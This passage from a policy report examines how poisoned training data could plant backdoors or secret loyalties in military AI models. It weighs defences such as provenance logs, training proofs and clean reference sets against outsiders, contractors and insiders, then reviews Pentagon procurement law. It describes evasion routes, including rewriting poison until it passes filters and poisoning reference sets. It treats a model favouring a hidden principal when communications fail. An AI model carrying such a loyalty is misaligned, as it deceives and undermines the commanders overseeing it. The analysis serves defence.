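An allow-list therefore stops the outsider only if no listed site publishes text from strangers. It does not stop the contractor, whom the supplier has already approved, or the insider. It also relies on accurate labels. Kandpal and colleagues left out several sources because people often republish copyrighted work under a false open licence. A poisoned document could likewise be labelled with a false but reputable origin.

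### Recording which model wrote each item

Harmless-looking text can pass on the traits of the model that wrote it, so a supplier needs to know which model wrote each synthetic item. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes a rule that let commercial models such as Claude and Gemini write the user's side of training conversations. Only open-weight models, which anyone can download, could write the assistant's replies. When the developers later audited the fine-tuning data, they found two places where text from commercial models had entered it. Codex, a commercial model from OpenAI, had written the user's side of 1,056 conversations, which the rule allowed. The developers also found a Tamil dataset whose free-software licence omitted the ban on commercial use that applies to the English dataset behind it.

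The record should include the full prompt as well as the model's name, since an employee at the contractor could have edited the system prompt. It should also include the exact version of the model, the random seed, the settings and the program that selected the outputs, so that an inspector could rerun some of the items and check that the same text comes out. Suppose the employee changed the prompt on one night out of 30. A random sample of 100 items would include at least one from that night 97% of the time, and rerunning it with the declared prompt would almost certainly produce different text.

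This check works even on number lists that look meaningless to a reader. But it requires software that reproduces a model's output exactly. Exact reproduction is difficult across different hardware, and a company that sells access to a hosted model may not offer it. The check also can't detect 250 poisoned documents that a contractor writes by hand and labels as human work.

An accurate record of text written by a teacher model would not reveal a trait that the teacher acquired in its own training. Reviewers can trace the data back only as far as the first model whose developer does not disclose its training data. Kandpal and colleagues avoided model-written text altogether for copyright reasons. A developer that did the same for security would have to give up a large part of modern training practice.

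### Proving what a model trained on

A supplier could keep perfect records of one dataset and train on another. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check for this, which they call proof-of-training-data:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item and combines the hashes into a single number, the seed.
2. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one item would change the whole order, so the developer can't later present a cleaner dataset that fits the same training run.
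3. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training.
4. A verifier tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the items that the model should just have processed.
5. The verifier repeats any suspicious stretch of training and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

The memorisation test uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. For an item *d* and a checkpoint *W*, memorisation is

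*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*.

The value tends to peak just after the model has trained on *d* and then declines. Using 1% of the data, the hashing and memorisation tests add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, and repeating suspicious stretches of training adds more.

The method cannot reliably detect 250 extra documents. The memorisation test works only on items that the verifier knows about, and the insider has not declared these. Repeating a stretch of training can reveal an addition, but hardware noise also makes two runs on the same data end with slightly different weights. The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested was 5% of one stretch, or about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as much text as the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments. They acknowledge that their method misses small additions and cannot detect a backdoor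 inserted through them. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed proving that a developer had *not* used certain data as a problem for future research. Liu and Sharma (2026) have since made progress on it in *Training Witnesses*, with software that writes a signed, append-only record as training proceeds. For each update to the weights, the software records a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the model before and after. A random draw then determines whether the software repeats that update and compares the results. Because the draw depends on the finished record, the trainer can't know beforehand which updates will be checked.

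If the software checks a fraction *p* of the updates, and someone has used undeclared data in *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Liu and Sharma spread additions of the size used in poisoning experiments evenly over the training run and detected them with near certainty by checking 1% of updates. The formula shows how much the chance of detection depends on how evenly the additions are spread.

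| Updates with undeclared data | Chance of detection when checking 1% | Share to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 92% | 1.2% |
| 25 | 22% | 11% |
| 4 | 4% | 53% |

The last row is realistic for an insider, since about four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples were enough in Souly and colleagues' tests on Pythia. Filling whole batches takes thousands of examples instead of a few hundred, but an insider can easily add more documents. Repeating half of all updates would increase training computation by roughly half.

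At the 1% rate, the system increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11% for a model with 2 billion parameters, the largest that Liu and Sharma tried. The practical version also assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with the program that signs the record, which an insider with full control of the machines might try to do. The theoretical guarantee is weaker against someone who edits the weights directly while trying to keep the fingerprint unchanged. Liu and Sharma tried this with a 100-million-parameter model, and the fingerprint still exposed every attempt they report.

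### How the three attackers fare

The table shows which controls would stop each person from getting the 250 documents into the model.

| Control | Outsider | Contractor | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy with a hash | no | no | yes, if someone else keeps the hash and the insider alters the copy |
| Signed log | no | no, but identifies the contractor | no, but identifies the account if the insider uses the normal route |
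| Second approval | no | no | yes, if the colleague compares hashes and does not collude |
| Allow-list | yes, if no listed site publishes strangers' text | no | no |
| Record of the writing model | no | only if the contractor misreports a model or prompt and an inspector reruns the item | same as for the contractor |
| Choi and colleagues' proof | no | no | no, the addition is too small |
| Liu and Sharma's record | no | no | 92% chance of detection if the documents affect 250 updates |

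The contractor is the hardest to stop because the documents arrive through an approved channel with accurate records. The supplier's main defence is still to inspect the content, which is at least practical for a delivery of a few hundred thousand items. The supplier could also have its own staff do the most sensitive writing.

### A clean reference set

Software that looks for poisoned data often needs a reference set, a small collection of items the developer trusts to be clean. It compares the remaining data with this set, or uses the set to test or repair the trained model. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) added some poisoned images to the reference sets of five such defences for image models.

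| Defence | Poisoned items in the reference set | Result with a clean set | Result with the poisoned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | 1 of 100 | finds 99.95% of poisoned images | finds 3.1% |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | backdoor works 12.6% of the time | works 81.8% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | scores 99.9 at spotting backdoored models (guessing scores 50) | scores 62.8 |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | backdoor works 18.8% of the time | works 62.7% |
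| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | model is 91.2% accurate | 81.8% accurate |

A handful of bad items in the reference set can ruin several of the five defences, but Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, overstate this when they describe all five as collapsing once less than 1% of the set is poisoned. I-BAU failed at 0.8% and two others at exactly 1%, but Neural Cleanse was tested at 3%. At 20%, MW-Net was still better than no defence, which gave 70% accuracy. The comparison includes no other contamination levels, so some of the defences might fail at lower ones.

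When poison is very rare, a reference set drawn at random will almost certainly be clean. If 250 of 20 billion documents were poisoned, the chance that 1,000 random documents would include one of them is about 1 in 80,000. If 90 of EdgeRunner's 1.6 million records were poisoned, the chance would be 5.5%. At the lowest share of poisoned data that Lamerton and Roger used for their loyalty, a set of 1,000 would contain about 31 poisoned items.

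The greater risk is that an attacker helps choose the reference set. A contractor who supplies model answers for comparison, or an insider who maintains the collection, could place eight poisoned items among 1,000. Checking by eye is unreliable. Han and colleagues cite Zeng's study, in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had subtle changes and correct labels.

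Zeng and colleagues developed software that automatically picks out a clean set of data. It searches for a split where a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. This assumes that poisoned items follow different patterns from clean ones. In tests with a wide range of attacks, every image it selected was clean. All of this work is on image classifiers. A language model's poisoned data could differ much less from its clean data, especially if the same teacher model generated both.

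### Whether defenders have the advantage

Davidson's January 2026 note for Forethought distinguishes three levels of security. Under Plan C, a company only audits its finished models, so an attacker can ignore the training data and replace the whole model. Plan B also prevents such replacements. Plan A adds a tamper-proof record of all the data used in training, and Davidson believes it would give defenders a strong advantage. He suspected the leading companies were still at Plan C.

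Part of the advantage is that a defender who keeps the data can search it again later with better tools. Without a complete record, the defender may never see the documents. Davidson thinks Plan B will probably be insufficient. Davidson also thinks companies will more likely than not have adopted Plan A by the time poisoning could lead to catastrophe, because AI will have made the engineering easier.

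His note also describes ways to beat Plan A. An attacker with access to a half-trained model might create innocent-looking data that pushes that specific model towards a loyalty. An insider could also keep rewriting poison until it passed the company's filter. Davidson suggests taking extra care with data made during training and keeping the filter's details from most staff. He proposes contests between attackers and defenders to test which measures work, but reports no results.

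In January, Davidson thought audits that only question a model could probably catch a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's experiment four months later gives reason to doubt this, since their auditors found almost nothing when they didn't know whom the model was loyal to. If audits are weaker than Davidson assumed, good records of the training data become more important.

Banerjee, who wrote *AI Integrity* with Aarne, argued in May 2026 that defenders have structural advantages against secret loyalties that they lack against AI systems that develop harmful goals by accident. Because a secret loyalty has a human author, defenders can imitate that person's methods, study the traces they leave, and keep an identified attacker away from every later model. Banerjee also expects attackers to use AI systems to do the technical work, so a company could search its employees' chat logs for the attackers'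 instructions.

Another of these advantages is that there are few plausible principals. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority ones, such as senior officials and heads of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 counting company insiders. A ministry would have to add its own officers, including General A, but testing even a few thousand names is manageable. The hard part is still guessing the circumstances that activate the loyalty, such as a loss of communications.

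Banerjee also suggests having models from several companies check each other, since one principal is unlikely to have compromised them all. This is reasonable against an insider's attack but less reassuring against poison on the open web, because many developers use the same crawls, encyclopedias and forums, and some train their models on text generated by a competitor's model. Provenance records would show which suppliers had used the same sources, so that a ministry could choose models with as little in common as possible.

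Provenance records show where a text came from but not what it teaches a model, which is the main objection to relying on them. When Aden-Ali and colleagues changed models' behaviour just by selecting ordinary items, every item would have had a clean record. The contractor's 250 documents raise the same problem. Complete records therefore shouldn't be treated as proof of clean data, but this doesn't refute Davidson's argument. Records remove ways of poisoning the data without leaving a trace, and they preserve evidence for anyone who later learns what to look for.

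### Using stored data after an incident

Suppose staff officers notice that their planning assistant favours General A whenever contact with the capital is lost. If the supplier kept its training data, investigators can extract every item that mentions the general or a loss of communications. If they find one that looks planted, the log will show which account or contractor added it, what else that source added and which other models were trained on it.

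Checkpoints can narrow the search. Investigators can test one from the middle of training to see whether it already favours the general, then repeat the test in the earlier half if it does or the later half if it doesn't. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten rounds. If the poison entered in a few batches, the search will end close to them. If it was spread across the whole run, investigators will learn only when the model had seen enough of it to change its behaviour. If the behaviour appeared only after post-training, the earlier checkpoints may show no sign of it.

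Investigators can test whether the suspicious items caused the behaviour by going back to a checkpoint from before the model processed them, training again without them and comparing the results. This is affordable for fine-tuning, but for pretraining it could mean repeating most of a very expensive run.

A few confirmed examples can also help to find the rest. Han and colleagues developed a method for images that compares each training item with a small set of items that experts have labelled as poisoned or clean. The score for item *i* is a weighted average of the labels *y*ⱼ, where 1 means poisoned and 0 means clean:

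score(*i*) = Σⱼ exp(*τ* *s*ᵢⱼ) *y*ⱼ / Σⱼ exp(*τ* *s*ᵢⱼ).

Here *s*ᵢⱼ measures how similar items *i* and *j* are, and *τ* controls how much more the closest matches count. An item that closely resembles known poison gets a score near 1. In tests with 500 poisoned images that needed no trigger, the method found at least 480 every time and discarded less than 2% of the training data. After this filtering, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time.

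At the same rate, investigators would find 240 of 250 poisoned documents. It is unknown whether the method would work as well on text. The method also depends on the planted items resembling one another, and an attacker who used several styles could leave investigators with examples of only one.

Testers can use stored data to decide what to test in a finished model before anything goes wrong, as Davidson suggests. Suppose a search of the training data finds 20 people who are praised unusually often, and officers list 50 situations in which a loyalty to one of them might matter. Testing all 1,000 combinations with 170 answers each, which gives a good chance of detecting a slant like the one towards General A, would require 170,000 answers from the suspect model and as many from a comparison model. Software can collect and score these in a reasonable time. At the usual 5% significance level,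 about 50 combinations would look suspicious by chance, so the testers could use new questions to retest every combination that looked suspicious.

An investigation depends on which records the supplier kept. Besides the training documents, investigators would want the checkpoints, the prompts given to teacher models, and the attempts and scores from reinforcement learning. Developers may have little commercial reason to store the prompts or the reinforcement learning records after training ends, so a customer that wants them has to ask before training starts.

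## What defence buyers can see and require

Whether investigators get such records depends on what the military demanded in the contract. The Pentagon is a useful example because it uses commercial models on a very large scale and much of the law governing its purchases is public.

### The models in service

The Pentagon's main portal for AI tools, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined it on 31 August 2026. All three are allowed to handle sensitive but unclassified information. An official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) said that by September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and about half a million used it nearly every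 day. When the second Trump administration began, only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, on "homebrew" models from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere.

Commercial models also run on classified networks. In September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved from Anthropic's Claude to other companies' models. According to Vincent, Michael added that users of Palantir's Maven Smart System liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) doubted in October that the military had stopped relying on Claude, but the reports of difficulty they cite date from March.

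Little is public about what the buyer knows of these models' origins. When the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced ChatGPT Mil, it described the product's security level, features and uses but not its training data. The security level concerns the cloud environment that stores and processes information. OpenAI's promise not to train on military data protects the department's secrets but gives it no information about what the model learned before delivery.

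Toh and Mullins argue that the military mostly rents its AI, which limits its ability to oversee the models and the data behind them. There is no public evidence that Pentagon staff can examine the training data of the models they use most, though the contracts may contain undisclosed inspection rights.

### What the official guidance recommends

The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency published with the FBI, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. Its intended readers include defence contractors and the owners of national security systems. The advice is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages these readers to review it. The table compares the main recommendations on training data with the evidence on small-scale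 poisoning.

| Subject | Recommendation | Weakness against a few hundred poisoned items |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Keep a signed, append-only record of changes to the data | An outsider's web page enters the record accurately, as a web page |
| Models from other companies | Get assurances about data and sources, and a certificate that the data contained nothing "known" to be compromised | A developer that missed the poison can sign truthfully |
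| Web-crawled data | Prefer items that appear on many sites, and avoid crawled data altogether without the resources to check it | Propagandists copy the same text across many sites |
| Filtering | Ask developers to attest to their methods and show test results | The results cover only the kinds of poison that the developer tested |
| Existing poison | Add clean data to outnumber it | Clean data did little to weaken many experimental backdoors |

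The certificate is only as reliable as the search behind it. The recommendation on filtering is more useful to a buyer, because it gives a ministry grounds to ask what share of planted test items the filter catches for each kind of poison. The agencies call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods.

The agencies published their advice to outnumber poisoned data with clean data five months before the 72-model experiment cast doubt on it. Clarke and colleagues later found that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. Adding clean data still makes sense against damage that depends on the proportion of poisoned data.

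The agencies also suggest that a gradual change in a model's performance points to the ordinary decline that happens as the world changes and the model becomes outdated, while an abrupt change points to an attacker. General A's assistant would show neither pattern, because its slant would be present from the first day of service and stay hidden until communications failed.

### What Congress has required

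Two sections of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, make parts of this advice mandatory for the Pentagon. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for the AI systems the Pentagon acquires. The framework must cover insider threats, tampering and risks to the supply chain, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks". The Pentagon must then change its contracting rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework.

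Congress defined the covered technology broadly enough to include the "data used in the development of such system". This gives the department a basis for writing rules about training data, but no right to see it. The section also ties the strictness of security to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. If the department reads that narrowly, contractors will have to guard the datasets they hold. That would make it harder for an insider to tamper with the data, but it would not help with a document that was poisoned before a crawler collected it.

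Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that this section and the one before it could prepare the military for outsiders and insiders who poison training data to make a model's goals diverge from its commanders' intentions. The text doesn't rule this out, but the outcome depends on whether the officials who write the framework ask suppliers only for access controls or also for evidence about what the training data contains.

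The other section, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address model tampering and supply chain attacks, and set standards for testing and auditing. A Congressional Research Service summary, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, lists data poisoning among the subjects the policy must cover, but that phrase appears only in section 1513. The department also had to give Congress a review of its existing practices by 31 August. It appears to have published neither the policy nor the review.

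Section 1513 requires a progress update in June but sets no deadline for completing its framework. Congress wanted the department to build on existing programmes where possible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks contractors' computer security. On 13 July the Pentagon suspended the second phase of that programme to reduce the burden on contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The suspension need not stop the AI rules, but the department may not be able to build them on this programme, which was the most obvious choice.

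A third provision, section 1533, requires a standard assessment of the AI models the department uses, including their development documentation. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that the framework isn't due until June 2027 and the assessments until January 2028, more than two years after GenAI.mil opened. The requirement covers systems with at least 500 users a year. A planning assistant used only in General A's headquarters might have 60 users and fall outside the requirement, although a loyalty in that assistant could matter more than one in a tool that fills in travel forms.

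The intelligence agencies may get more access to training data than other defence buyers. Section 6602 of the NDAA requires their chief information officer to draft template contract terms that cover rights to AI datasets and reduce dependence on proprietary information, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). This is the closest the act comes to a standard access clause, but its value will depend on the wording and on whether suppliers accept it.

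Basumallik and colleagues also describe the act as banning certain foreign AI products, such as those of DeepSeek. Such a ban does not remove text that the banned products have already generated for training other models. NVIDIA, a Pentagon supplier, used a DeepSeek model to generate training conversations for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Traits pass less reliably between unrelated models, so this does not prove danger, but a buyer that avoids a developer's models should also ask whether they generated training data for the models it buys.

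The administration has mostly pressed for speed. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its procurement so that it can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. It also called for AI systems that "respect the chain of command". A model loyal to General A would not do that, but the phrase comes from an instruction about autonomous weapons and sets no test for loyalty.

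Further rules may come in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly. A separate bill before Congress, S. 4656, treats poisoning, or a compromise of the supply chain used to train a model, as an incident. Such reporting would help the department learn from a poisoning that somebody had noticed.

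### The power to refuse a supplier

The U.S. Secretary of Defense and the heads of the services can exclude a supplier from work on national security systems, even if they can't see its training data. This power comes from *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* (10 U.S.C. 3252), which defines the risk as the chance that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system in order to spy on it or degrade it.

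A backdoor fits this definition well. A hidden loyalty may not, because the law leaves "adversary" undefined and the principal could be an American executive or General A himself. To use the power, the secretary needs a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on a risk assessment by a third. The secretary must also find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. The officials must find a significant risk, but they do not need proof that anyone poisoned the data.

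The law contains no power to inspect a supplier's datasets, but it may offer an indirect way to assess them. The department can make supply-chain risk a factor in scoring bids and exclude a company that scores too low. The law does not seem to prevent it from scoring the evidence a company provides about its training data. Under the standard contract notice, *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), officials may consider both public and non-public information.

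In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, a leading AI developer, a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. The public dispute involved no claim of poisoned data, so it shows that the department can cut off a major supplier but not how it would judge evidence of tampering.

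### Civilian transparency rules

Public disclosure laws give military buyers some information about training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets. It exempts systems that are built for national security, military or defence purposes and offered only to a federal entity. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

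ChatGPT Mil probably falls under the Californian exemption, but the public version of ChatGPT does not, so a ministry can read the training-data summary for the commercial product, which presumably shares much of its training with the military one. Such summaries describe only broad sources and would never reveal 250 poisoned documents, though they could help a buyer judge how far two suppliers rely on the same material. The Californian rule may not last, since Basumallik and colleagues expect that the 2027 defence act could include another attempt to override state AI laws.

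### Three purchases compared

How much assurance a buyer can get depends mainly on which data it holds. The table gives a rough judgement for three kinds of purchase and distinguishes poison that a reader would recognise from poison that looks ordinary.

| Purchase | Data the buyer can see | Assurance against recognisable poison | Assurance against ordinary-looking poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model | none of the pretraining data | moderate at best | very low |
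| Model tuned by a contractor | all the tuning records, but not the base model's data | high for the tuning stage | low, unless the buyer also tests the model against its base |
| Purpose-built target recogniser | potentially everything | high | moderate |

For the commercial model, a ministry must rely on evidence that the supplier produces. It could ask for the filter's recall on planted items, the results of training runs with harmless backdoors at several doses, and a list of teacher models. It could also require the supplier to keep an unaltered copy of the data for later searches. If the ministry sends the supplier a list of officers it suspects a model might serve, an insider there could learn what the ministry is looking for. Having security-cleared inspectors run the searches on the supplier's premises would avoid most of that problem.

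These measures improve the buyer's chances of catching the kinds of poison that somebody thought to test for. They do little against a loyalty that someone has trained into the model with normal-looking documents, so the buyer has to control that risk through how it uses the model. A slanted summary of a travel policy does little harm, but a slanted comparison of plans during a dispute over command could do a great deal, so a headquarters should not rely on one model's ranking there.

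A contractor's tuning set is different because a small team can read all of it. If the set held 90 poisoned records and readers had a one-in-two chance of recognising each, they would almost certainly find some. If that chance were one in a thousand, as it might be if the records were competent staff papers that lean towards General A, the chance of finding any would be 8.6%, and a second full reading would raise it only to 16.5%.

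The buyer can test more effectively here because it can get the model from before the tuning. It can put the same questions to both versions and look for changes that favour particular people, which is how Lamerton and Roger define a triggered loyalty. It could also tune several copies, leaving out a different author's records each time, and see which omission removes a suspicious slant. Both tests work only if the questions include the circumstance that activates the loyalty, and neither would expose a loyalty already in the base model. A ministry that wants more certainty can do the tuning itself from its own documents, which removes the risk from the contractor but not from insiders.

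A target recogniser offers the best prospects. The government can hash each image as its own sensors record it, and the model chooses from a fixed list of categories, so Levine and Feizi's voting method applies directly. The guarantee is much stronger if contractors label the images but cannot alter them. Battlefield images would be harder to classify than the small photographs Levine and Feizi used, so a programme would have to take its own measurements, but it could then state how many labels can be corrupted without changing a decision.

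Government ownership of the training images does not by itself guarantee that a model is free of poisoning. An enemy decides what its vehicles look like, so it may influence the pictures that military sensors take. A developer may also start from a public image model trained on web data that the buyer has never seen. Sometimes the government owns less than it seems to. Toh and Mullins note that taxpayers funded the Maven Smart System but Palantir owns it, and that it mixes data from military sensors with material from data brokers and the open web.

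### The case for buying frontier models anyway

Supporters can point out that the alternative, a weaker model, has its own risks. The Pentagon tried in-house models, and 80,000 people used them. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with a private Claude subscription at home could match four hours on government systems. Staff who find the official tools so slow may be tempted to use outside tools for work. A general assistant trained only on government documents would also lose a lot of capability, as the poor scores of the KL3M data suggest.

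The poisoning risk is also uncertain, because nobody has shown that a few hundred web documents can plant a loyalty in a finished commercial model. Losing a good assistant, by contrast, would affect planners and logisticians every day. Most of what they ask GenAI.mil to do is paperwork, which another person usually reads before anyone acts on it.

Buying from several companies reduces the danger further. Michael calls the Pentagon's past reliance on a single model a mistake, though his concern was falling behind the frontier. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents the enlarged portal as a chance to get a second and third opinion. If each of three models has an independent 10% chance of favouring General A in a crisis, the chance that at least two of them do is 2.8%, so a headquarters that follows the majority is much safer than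 one with a single model. If half of each model's risk comes from a source that all three share, such as the same web pages, the figure rises to about 5.8%, which is still lower than the 10% for a single model.

### The case against

Opponents can answer that a hidden fault is very hard to correct once a military depends on the model. The Pentagon decided in early 2026 to stop using Claude, and the whole department knew why. More than six months later, a tenth of the classified work had still not moved. If investigators found a hidden loyalty in a model during a war, commanders might have to keep using it for months, knowing that somebody else had shaped its advice.

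Wide use also adds to the buyer's risk. Harper reports that personnel had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April. A slight bias in one model could affect thousands of decisions, and each would look reasonable to the person checking it. Second opinions help only if people ask for them, and staff who use AI to save time will often accept the first answer.

Licensing a system also weakens the military's ability to notice problems with it. In Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*, Toh and Mullins argue that licensing Maven from Palantir discourages the military from building the know-how to understand the system's risks. They want the government to rebuild that capacity, especially over the data that models learn from, and to accept the extra cost. They do not propose that it stop buying commercial technology.

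The objection is strongest where a small slant can change who commands or whom a weapon strikes, and fairly weak for travel forms and policy summaries. For the sensitive uses, the Pentagon could require the tests and records described above before buying a model. Suppliers might refuse, since they guard their training data closely, but the department has considerable leverage. It was prepared to drop the first company whose models ran on its classified networks rather than accept two limits on their use.
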